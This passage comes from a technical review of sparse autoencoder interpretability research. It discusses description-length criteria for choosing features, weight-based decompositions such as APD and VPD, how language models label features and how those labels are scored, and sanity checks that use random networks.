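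This last result seems to conflict with the finding of stable regions, because both experiments blend activations and only one finds a jump. The path between the two blended activations may partly explain the difference. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Wednesday to Thursday is 90% of the radius from the center, close to the curve. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the center, far from the activation for any day.

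*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared moving activations along a curve with moving them in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's predictions passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, but along the straight line they jumped between days that aren't next to each other, which the researchers call teleportation. Predictions can therefore jump on a straight path even when the network represents the quantity smoothly.

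*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related problem with predictions that follow a bell curve. The researchers moved a model's activations in a straight line from those for predictions centred on 300 towards those for 700. By the time the predictions centred on 500, their spread was much too wide. Moving along the curve formed by the activations kept the spread close to the original as the centre shifted.

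These results make a jump weaker evidence of a boundary between features, but they don't explain away every stable region. The experimenters could find the curve because they were studying quantities with known intermediate values, such as the number of characters left in a line. No such curve is known for the blends of "very" and "in", and there may not be one, since a text can't contain a word that is 30% "very" and 70% "in".

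## Judging features by how well they compress

An SAE can divide the same smooth curve into ten features or a hundred, and its loss is often lower with a hundred. Researchers therefore need another way to decide which set of features best describes the activations. One proposal is to choose the set that would let someone send the activations to another person in the shortest message.

### Where sparsity alone leads

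Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the usual loss pushes SAEs towards the extreme case that Gao and colleagues described, with a separate unit for every activation. For example, two units along the axes can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7, while a single unit in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct it with a strength of 5. A single unit aligned with the activation always needs less total strength than two units with different directions, so adding one lowers the L1 penalty whenever two such units are active together.

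With a wide enough dictionary, one of the best solutions is therefore to have one unit per activation. Activations can share a unit if they lie in the same direction from the SAE's fixed offset, and an optimal dictionary gains nothing from more units once every error is below a threshold set by the penalty. Otherwise the splitting continues. The result is perfectly sparse but only lists the data, so it can't show what two German sentences have in common.

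### Counting bits

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length (MDL) principle favours the model that lets us send the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to send the model itself. A model that just lists the data does badly by this standard because it is as long as the data.

Suppose 20 features are active out of 16,384. To name them, a sender has to pick out one of all the possible sets of 20, which takes

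$$\log_2 \binom{16{,}384}{20} \approx 219 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose 20 features are active for each input. Identifying them takes about 219 bits with a dictionary of 16,384 features and about 259 bits with a dictionary of 65,536. If each feature's strength takes another 7 bits, the totals are about 359 and 399 bits. The larger dictionary gives a shorter message only if it needs 17 or fewer active features for the same accuracy, whereas by sparsity alone, 19 would count as an improvement.

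Zemel and Hinton (1993) applied the principle to neural networks early on, in *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*. They gave each hidden unit of an autoencoder a position in an imaginary low-dimensional space, and trained the units' activity to form a bump of a standard shape in that space. The sender then has to transmit only the centre of the bump, however many units are active. When the inputs came from different classes, the learned map of positions became discontinuous.

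A short description is therefore possible without sparse activity. The features that track character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a modern example. Naming two active features out of 10 million takes more than 45 bits. But these features lie in order along a curve, so one could instead send the count, a number from 1 to 150, in about 7 bits.

### The SAE as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied MDL to SAEs. In their scheme, the sender runs the encoder and transmits the feature strengths, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation approximately. The description length is

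$$DL = \text{bits for the strengths} + \text{bits for the decoder}$$

The sender transmits the decoder only once, so it adds fewer bits per activation as the dataset grows, and Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out. They also don't count bits for errors. Instead, they compare only SAEs that meet a set tolerance, which can limit either the reconstruction error or the rise in the language model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations.

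If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost per activation is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues used this to compare three ways of sending an activation from GPT-2, with $B = 7$.

| Code | Numbers sent | Bits per number | Total bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 768 | 7 | 5,376 |
| An SAE with 25,000 features | 65 | 7 + 14.6 | 1,405 |
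| One feature for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

*Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits for the last row. In the comments on the forum version, one author explains that they multiplied 1,999 by 7, although the paper's formula adds the two. With addition, the SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are treated as exact. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out the size of the decoder, which would be enormous for a dictionary with a feature for every possible text.

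### Features that make sense separately

The text itself is a far shorter code than any of these. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so each token takes less than 16 bits, and a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 can calculate every activation exactly from the text. The copy is large, but the sender has to transmit it only once. This code explains nothing about the activations, so a short description is not necessarily an explanation.

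Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such codes with a further requirement, independent additivity. If $e(z)$ is the explanation of a set of feature strengths $z$, then

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

This means we can understand each feature separately and combine the explanations, as we do with the words in "big blue bouncy ball". Otherwise we would have to study how features interact, and 16,384 features form 134 million pairs. An SAE's decoder meets the requirement because it only adds up directions, but GPT-2 used as a decoder does not meet it.

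Under this requirement, the total description length is the sum of the features' separate costs. A feature that is simply on or off, and is on for a fraction $p$ of tokens, costs an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token. Rare features are cheap because the receiver can usually expect them to be off.

This measure and sparsity can lead to different decisions about when to split features. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one unit for each, or three units, for "A only", "B only" and "both".

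| How often A and B occur together | Average active units, two-unit SAE | Average active units, three-unit SAE | Bits, two-unit SAE | Bits, three-unit SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Sparsity favours the extra unit in both cases, but description length favours it only when A and B usually occur together.

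Minimising description length can also favour keeping general features whole. An SAE with feature absorption might have separate units for "bird" and "other animal". Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code that first sends whether an animal is present and, only if so, whether it is a bird. This code is always shorter than sending the two units separately, provided the decoder has the same hierarchy built in. But the difference can be too small to do much to discourage feature absorption. If 10% of tokens mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, the description length falls only from 0.573 to 0.569 bits per token.

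Independent additivity is a disadvantage when features lie on a curve. The features for character counts make sense mainly as a group, so a code that treats each one separately can't use the 7-bit shortcut. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for groups of features that are active together, but we would then have to interpret the whole group as a single feature with several dimensions.

### Strokes in handwritten digits

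To test the method, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They varied the number of units and the sparsity, but kept the mean squared error on test images at about 0.0150. They then rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably affecting the error. Using about 5 bits per active feature changed the error by only about 0.0001. They calculated the description length from how often each feature took each rounded value.

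The SAEs fell into three groups:

- Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits. Their description length grew in proportion to the number of active features, because most of the cost came from sending strengths.
- Very wide SAEs with few active features learned shapes close to whole digits. Naming the active features made their descriptions long.
- The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes. Its features looked like longer pen strokes that several digits could share.

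This is encouraging because the method selected strokes without anyone rating the features. But the researchers judged by eye that strokes were the most meaningful features, and they used images whose natural parts are familiar to us. They note that the result can depend on the error tolerance and the dataset. They did not repeat the search on a language model, where it would take a lot of compute because each setting needs its own SAE.

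### Two explanations of one activation

Standard SAEs have a further problem, which is that accuracy and sparsity may not determine which features explain an activation. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 1) then has two exact descriptions:

$$1\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1.75\,(1,0) + 1.25\,(-0.6,\,0.8)$$

Each description uses two features. If the features (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) have different labels, the same activation has two different explanations. The encoder returns only one description, but a different encoder trained for the same decoder could return the other. An L1 penalty would favour the first description, because its strengths total 2 rather than 3. But researchers mostly adopted that penalty because the number of active features is hard to optimise directly.

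Description length gives a better reason for choosing between descriptions, since common strengths take fewer bits to encode than rare ones. Suppose the (1, 0) feature has a strength near 1 on a quarter of the tokens where it is active, and near 1.75 on one in 64. Encoding those strengths takes 2 and 6 bits respectively, so the description with the strength near 1 is shorter if the rest of each description takes the same number of bits. Two descriptions can still tie, and we can't conclude from this that the network itself treats the more common combination as the right one.

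### Sending a state as two changes

Description length is also relevant to whether features represent states or changes. Suppose one of 16,384 features stays on for 100 tokens. Naming it takes 14 bits, so naming it at every token takes 1,400 bits. A sender could instead report only when it turns on and off. Each report takes 14 bits to name the feature and about 6.6 bits to give one of 100 positions, so the two reports take about 41 bits in total.

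These messages contain only changes, but a receiver who remembers the last message knows the state at every token. A code that sends only changes can therefore convey a state, as in Barlow's account of efficient coding. Someone who examined only the messages would find features for changes and miss the state feature in the receiver's memory.

The saving depends on how long features stay on. Reporting a feature's start and end takes fewer bits than naming it at every token only if it stays on for at least three tokens. Naming it takes 14 bits for one token and 28 for two. Most features in Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAEs faded within a token, so reporting the start and end would help mainly with the few slow ones.

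The MDL-SAE calculation leaves out this saving because it computes the description length of each token separately. It therefore assumes that feature strengths at different tokens are independent, as Lubana and colleagues found standard SAEs do.

Networks don't necessarily use the shorter code either. Pythia-70M's German neuron is active on consecutive tokens of German text, which is closer to the 1,400-bit code than to the 41-bit one. A transformer has no channel in which repetition makes the message longer, and repeating "German" at every token makes the information available wherever later layers use it.

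### Is the shortest description the clearest?

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue that the shortest description is often not the easiest to understand. If so, we still need to ask people whether features make sense. They measure how far an SAE's directions mix several true concepts, and examine what is lost when mixing is forbidden. Their "rate" is the number of active features, not a number of bits.

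They prove that a stricter limit on mixing can never reduce the number of active features needed for a given accuracy. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. Their more informative result shows when mixing helps, under simplifying assumptions such as perpendicular concepts that are either on or off. Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, but the SAE has only two units and uses them for B and C. Replacing the unit for B with one for "A and B" reduces the error if B occurs with A more often than without it in the training data.

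The same pressure remains when we count bits. In the earlier table, adding a unit for "both" also shortened the description when A and B usually occurred together. Sometimes we want such a unit, since "Golden Gate" is a concept in its own right. But two unrelated topics that often appear on the same web page would get a joint unit for the same reason.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it trained vision SAEs to account for the spatial structure of images. The features became more interpretable and their maps more coherent with all four sparsity methods tested, but reconstruction became modestly worse.

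Evidence from language models is less clear. Mencattini and colleagues compared published SAEs for a Gemma model using nine automatic scores from the SAEBench benchmark. Their theory led them to expect more mixed features in an SAE with fewer active features and a lower error. But for TopK SAEs, a score based on a language model's explanations of the features was better for that kind of SAE in 89% of comparisons. They conclude that the score is unreliable. However, the theory limits the best possible SAEs and doesn't determine how any two actual SAEs compare, so the SAEs that compressed better may really have been easier to understand.

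### Compressing the weights

An SAE could compress activations well and still describe something the network doesn't use. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore applied MDL to a network's weights. A network may store the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread over several layers, but most inputs don't require that fact. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), writes the full list of weights $\theta$ as a sum of components,

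$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

It trains the components to add up to the original weights, to reproduce the network's output on each input using as few components as possible, and to be individually simple. A component is simple if its matrices have low rank, meaning they read from and write to few independent directions.

For example, a matrix $W$ that stores the three features from the first section has their arrows in the plane as its columns. $W$ is the sum of three rank-1 matrices, each with one arrow in its original column and zeros elsewhere. When only feature 1 is active, the arrows in the other two matrices are multiplied by zero, so removing those matrices doesn't change the output.

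APD found components like these in a small network with five features in two dimensions. The components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. In a network that computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function, but some components also computed part of another function.

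APD is impractical for large networks because each component is as big as the whole network. It also requires researchers to choose the number of components in advance, and it estimates their importance from gradients, which can be misleading. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces the components with rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. For each input, a small trained function gives every piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between its $g$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. If a piece has $g = 0$, removing any fraction of it must therefore leave the output unchanged.

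*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied this method to GPT-2-small. Removing one or two pieces made the model less likely to link Tiger Woods with "golf" but hardly changed its predictions about unrelated facts.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, also searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. They explain why this matters using a hypothetical decomposition with a separate component for every input, each built to reproduce the right output for that input. This is the one-feature-per-input dictionary again, and it needs only one component at a time. But the other components interfere with the output if they can also be switched on, so VPD's training rejects this solution.

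The resulting decomposition used an average of 205 pieces per token out of about 10,000. Across four training runs, the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, but the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD avoids endless splitting, at least in a small model.

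It is also more direct evidence about what the network uses, because the test removes weights and checks the output. The short description is still incomplete. Running the model with only the pieces marked as important raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its training. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces also mattered a great deal. When a search looked for harmful combinations, the output diverged from the original by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40 after 320 steps.

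Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a useful description need not survive every such attack, because an unlikely combination of removals can exploit random interference. They don't know how much robustness is enough. They also point out that using few weights is only a proxy for a simple computation, and that there is no general measure of how simple a computation is.

VPD may not scale well. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that VPD performed poorly on Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, with an interpretability score of 0.22 on Qwen-3-8b compared with 0.37 on GPT-2. The paper proposes a rival method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

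The pieces that VPD finds also don't fit neatly into the categories of state and change. Two pieces in the model's second attention layer, which together direct attention to recent tokens, were important on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, yet they don't represent any lasting condition of the text. Their importance at a token shows that the network needs a particular operation there.

### Networks designed to compress

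Researchers have also built transformers around compression. Yaodong Yu, Yi Ma and colleagues introduced one called CRATE in 2023. They derived its layers from an objective called sparse rate reduction, which asks for token representations $Z$ that maximise

$$R(Z) - R_c(Z) - \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0$$

Here $R(Z)$ estimates the bits needed to encode all the representations together at a fixed precision, and $R_c(Z)$ estimates the bits needed to encode them using a set of learned low-dimensional subspaces. The last term counts the nonzero entries. The objective favours representations that are varied overall but lie close to a few low-dimensional subspaces and have few nonzero entries. In each layer, a step resembling attention reduces $R_c$, and a step resembling Olshausen and Field's search for strengths makes the representation sparser.

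CRATE classified images nearly as well as standard vision transformers, so a network can classify images well by compressing its representations layer by layer. This doesn't show that ordinary transformers also compress their representations this way, because their designers did not derive the layers from a compression objective and their training optimizes only for good predictions.

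## How features are named and how names are tested

An SAE's features are identified only by number. Researchers need to describe a feature in words before they can use it in a monitor, and nobody can label millions of features by hand. So they use language models to write the labels, and usually to test them.

### From activating texts to a label

OpenAI researchers introduced the usual method for single neurons in 2023. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version for SAE features. It has three steps:

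1. Run the language model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a second language model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask it to describe the pattern.
3. Give the label to a scorer, usually another language model, and test how well it can predict from the label where the feature is active in other passages.

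Labels based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be specific but miss its weaker activations. Including passages from the full range of activation strengths covers more cases but can make the label too vague to be useful.

There are several ways to do the third step. Paulo and colleagues compared five of them with people's ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | The scorer's task | Correlation with human ratings |
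|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predict the feature's strength at every token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Predict the passage's text with and without the label's help | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Measure how similar the label and the passage are in meaning | 0.32 |

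Simulation is the oldest of these and costs at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection.

### What a high score leaves open

A scorer can sometimes do well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their labels. The passages in which a feature was active were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over passages with and without the feature. The language models that did the original scoring reached 0.838.

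Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in the passages without the feature were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. The original scorers rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it was wrong, so they probably weren't using it. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label can do better.

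OpenAI's simulation data had a similar flaw, because the files listed the most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout the first five passages gave a correlation of 0.227 with the true activation strengths, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen then built a fairer test from ordinary text cut at random places. Using the real labels, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331, which fell to 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. Labels can therefore contain real information, and comparing them with shuffled labels is a simple way to check whether they do.

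Scores also depend on which passages are in the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the share was 0.86 when they reworded the labels but about zero when they drew new example passages from the same texts. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. The draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

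When the share is near zero, we shouldn't choose individual features by their scores on a single draw. The labels aren't necessarily bad, since the share could also be near zero if they were all about equally good. Fuzzing agreed best with people in the earlier comparison, but its scores were unstable even when only the wording of the label changed, with a share of 0.24.

### Naming a feature by what it does

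Even a label that predicts perfectly where a feature is active may not describe its effect on the model. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of naming features by their effects. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits, as Bricken and colleagues did for their one-layer model, and labels the feature from the tokens it promotes most. The other increases the feature's strength while the model processes random prompts and uses the tokens whose logits change most.

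They tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not. For the output test, the model under study wrote three sets of texts, one with the labeled feature amplified and two with different random features amplified. A judge then had to pick the set that matched the label, and guessing would succeed a third of the time. On SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, labels based on activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for labels based on promoted tokens, but they generally did better on the input test. Combining both kinds of evidence improved both scores by 6 to 10 percentage points in Gemma-2.

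The two kinds of label often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed the tests:

- For 41 features, the labels were similar.
- For 23, one was a more general version of the other.
- For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together.
- For 13, they had no clear connection.

One feature was active mainly on text about business competition but promoted words about war. This combination suggests that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the text that activates the feature, or only on the words it promotes, would mislead someone who wanted to use it to change the model's behaviour.

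Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. In the layer they studied, features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. A feature with a low score may therefore be meaningful but have a label that describes the texts that activate it instead of its effect on what the model writes.

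### Names from weights and directions

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, dispense with example texts and compare a feature's weights directly with the model's vocabulary:

$$\text{tokens recognised: } W_E\, e_i, \qquad \text{tokens promoted: } W_U\,\text{norm}(d_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's row in the SAE's encoder, $d_i$ is its direction, $W_E$ contains the embedding of every token, and $W_U$ converts the residual stream into logits. They count a feature as having a clear token meaning if its top tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

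About 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met this standard for promoted tokens, with fewer in the middle layers than at either end. The percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set using a single layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, recognised tokens gave clear meanings mostly in the early layers and promoted tokens mostly in the late ones. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature with a clear meaning changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did.

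Many features without a clear token meaning may instead affect attention. Liu and Deng also multiplied each feature's direction by the weights of the next attention layer to see whether the feature affects which tokens a token attends to or how much attention it receives. Removing the features this calculation identified changed attention much more than removing matched features did. A name such as "German text" would not describe this role, even if the feature were active mostly on German.

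Another approach is to train a language model to name a direction. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's direction to the model's activations as it processes a fixed prompt, then train the later layers to output the feature's label. They trained the best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, on 48,000 labelled features. On three test sets of features left out of training, its labels agreed with the reference labels 52%, 81% and 56% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% before training. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a similar method and tests its labels on both inputs and outputs.

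The reference labels for SAEVerbalizer came from activating texts, so high agreement shows that a direction contains enough information to reproduce such a label, but not that the label is right. In one disagreement, the reference label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's was "forever". In the texts that activated this feature most, the strongest activation was always on the word "forever", so the shorter label was more accurate. Meng and colleagues selected this case, so it doesn't show how often the trained model's label is better.

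### What labels leave out

None of these methods involves asking when a feature turns on and off. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the 16 strongest contexts for a feature, with the active token marked, and asked for a short description of what the feature captures. This encourages the model to describe the token. One resulting label mentions "double-angle-bracket markup", which the prompt had apparently added to mark the token.

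Labels for language features have the same limitation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists two features from one layer whose labels both describe Russian morphemes, the parts of words. Either label could fit a feature that is active throughout Russian text or one that is active at certain points in it.

The usual scores may not reveal the mistake either. Suppose a feature fires only on the first German token after English, but its label is "German text". A detection test contains passages where the feature is active and random passages where it is inactive. All of the active passages include German, and perhaps 1% of the inactive ones do. The scorer would be right about all of the active passages and 99% of the inactive ones, for an accuracy of 99.5%. The same label would score only slightly higher for a feature that fired throughout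 German text.

Simulation is more sensitive to timing. In a 32-token passage that switches to German at token 17, a scorer using this label would predict activity on 16 tokens, but the feature would be active on only one. The correlation would be 0.18. That score might not lead anyone to suspect a timing error, since GPT-4's simulations of neurons averaged 0.160. The input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues uses only the highest activation in each sentence, so it can't distinguish brief features from lasting ones.

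Labels for features that track position fail in a related way. In its study of line breaks, T-Tech compared its position features with their labels on Neuronpedia. The labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. An explainer given a few marked words is unlikely to count the characters before them. Naming features by their effect may not help, because words from the vocabulary describe position poorly, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out.

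### A five-part test

We could instead test timing directly, using the first section's text, which switches from English to German at token 40 and back at token 80. Suppose the text ends at token 119 and its sentences are about ten tokens long. The table illustrates what each hypothesis predicts and does not report results.

| Recording | Smooth state feature | Change feature | State feature with a sharp boundary |
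|---|---|---|---|
| At the switch, tokens 38–42 | Rises, perhaps over several tokens | Spikes at token 40 | Jumps to high strength |
| Well inside the passage, tokens 55–65 | On | Off | On |
| At the return, tokens 78–82 | Falls, perhaps gradually | Spikes again, or a separate feature does | Drops suddenly |
| After shuffling the sentences | On for about 40 tokens, in separate blocks | Up to eight spikes instead of two | On for about 40 tokens, if one sentence is enough to cross the boundary |
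| As German words replace English ones | Average strength rises steadily | Average strength rises, then falls back to zero | Little response, then a jump |

The last recording needs many versions of the same text, each with a larger share of German words. If each word is German with probability $p$, independently of the others, two neighbouring words are in different languages with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

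This is 18% when a tenth of the words are German, 50% when half are, and zero when all are. A change feature should therefore be most active in the evenly mixed text, where a state feature would be at about half its maximum activity.

The average strength of a detector for individual German words would also rise steadily with $p$. To rule it out, we should look at the remaining English words, on which a feature for the language of the passage should become partly active as the surrounding text becomes more German. The choice of words also matters. Deng and colleagues found that a Spanish beginning activated the Spanish feature more on French nouns than on Korean ones, and that the effect was greater in deeper layers.

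Each recording has pitfalls. Features for a concept can fire at scattered positions, so we should average over a span inside the passage instead of relying on token 60 alone. A state feature might also turn off late, as some of Bhalla and colleagues' features did in joined texts. JumpReLU and TopK create their own jumps, so the last recording should use the feature's value before the SAE applies its cut-off.

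Two studies recorded this value around real switches of language. *SASFT* (2025) found that the Chinese feature's value gradually increased before a model unexpectedly switched to Chinese. *Qwen-Scope* reports the same pattern in five models, with a peak at the first Chinese token. Both studies averaged over many texts, and the average would rise gradually even if the value jumped suddenly in each text, two tokens before the switch in some and five in others. We would need traces from single texts to tell whether the value rises gradually or jumps.

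*Qwen-Scope* also tested whether the feature affects switching by removing the feature's direction from the token just before the switch. This made switching less common, while removing an irrelevant language's direction had almost no effect. The signal before the switch therefore helps cause it, which couldn't be concluded from the timing alone.

### Predicting an error and causing it

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for the same difference between prediction and cause in features associated with wrong answers. They ran Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice datasets, varying the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. Classifiers using SAE features predicted whether an answer was wrong with an AUC of 0.72.

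Such a feature might respond to the layout of the question, the topic or the letter of the correct answer. The researchers scored each feature for four such influences and excluded those in the top fifth on any of them. This and other filters reduced the candidates from 81,304 to 2,205. The researchers chose 55 of these for intervention, partly by whether the features' directions favoured right or wrong answers.

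They then set each feature to zero or to its average, or increased it, while the model processed the question or the answer options. This changed the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong one by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.146 for random active features. It corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random features. The chosen features do have more influence, but changing them is not a useful way to correct errors, because across 41,280 interventions, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. The direction of a feature's effect also varied with the prompt's wording and the order of the answers.

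The researchers also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false statements. It predicted errors with an AUC of 0.775, but classifiers built from random features reached 0.761. Of HalluSAE's features, 95.5% failed the test for irrelevant influences, far more than the 59% of all features that would fail if the four scores were unrelated. Changing HalluSAE's features at the end of the prompt moved the logit gap by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as changing the chosen features there, but did not correct answers at a detectably higher rate.

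A label such as "the model is about to make a mistake" could therefore be wrong about what its feature does, even if the label predicts errors fairly well and the feature has a large effect on the output. The audit also doesn't show whether these features are states or changes, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues recorded only each feature's highest strength within the question or the options.

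## Whether the features belong to the network or to the method

A label can predict where an SAE feature is active even if the network doesn't use anything like that feature. SAE features could be properties the network computes with, regularities of the text that would appear in any network's activations, or by-products of the rule that keeps most of the SAE's units inactive. A feature's activations are good evidence about what the network represents only if the feature belongs to the network.

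The best argument that the features belong to the network is that its activations have few alternative sparse descriptions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider a network whose activations are sums of at most $K$ feature directions, with every such combination occurring. They prove that, if the directions are distinct enough, only one dictionary with the same number of features and the same sparsity describes the activations exactly. A smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ features for some activations. Suppose someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they need another word meaning "without the sidewalk", so "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better words to start with.

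Sparse features could come from the data, because language is itself sparse. A sentence concerns only a few of all possible topics, so even a network that just passed its input along would have sparse structure in its activations. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features* proposes mixing five SAE features with five invented ones and testing whether anyone can identify the real ones from the model's weights, without using the dataset. If the features belonged only to the data, no one could identify them this way.

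The case that features come from the sparsity rule is that an SAE's loss determines how many features it divides a smooth circle into. The SAE's design also affects the directions it learns. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found that tighter constraints on the encoder reduced the overlap between features that are active together (*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*).

### Networks that have learned nothing

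If SAE features come from what a network has learned, an untrained network shouldn't have good ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each. The first had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, the second was the same but kept the trained embeddings, and the third had the model's weights from before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token, so no token had a consistent representation.

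They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still give "dog" the same embedding each time, so an SAE can find a unit for "dog" that is easy to label. To look for more abstract features, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token scores 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight scores 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but was generally lower in random ones, where features did not become less tied to particular tokens with depth.

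A well-labelled feature for a single word is therefore little evidence that the network has learned anything. A late-layer feature that responds to many different words with a common meaning, such as a feature for German text, is better evidence. But attention in a random network also mixes in earlier tokens, so a claim that the German feature stays active through a passage needs its own comparison with a random network. In the first Othello study, the researchers made this kind of comparison by also training their probes on an untrained network.

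### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and made part of the SAE random instead. They fixed either the feature directions or the encoder at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with ordinary ones.

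| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, JumpReLU | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing score, BatchTopK | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Labels for BatchTopK features scored 0.88 when the directions stayed near their starting points and 0.90 with full training.

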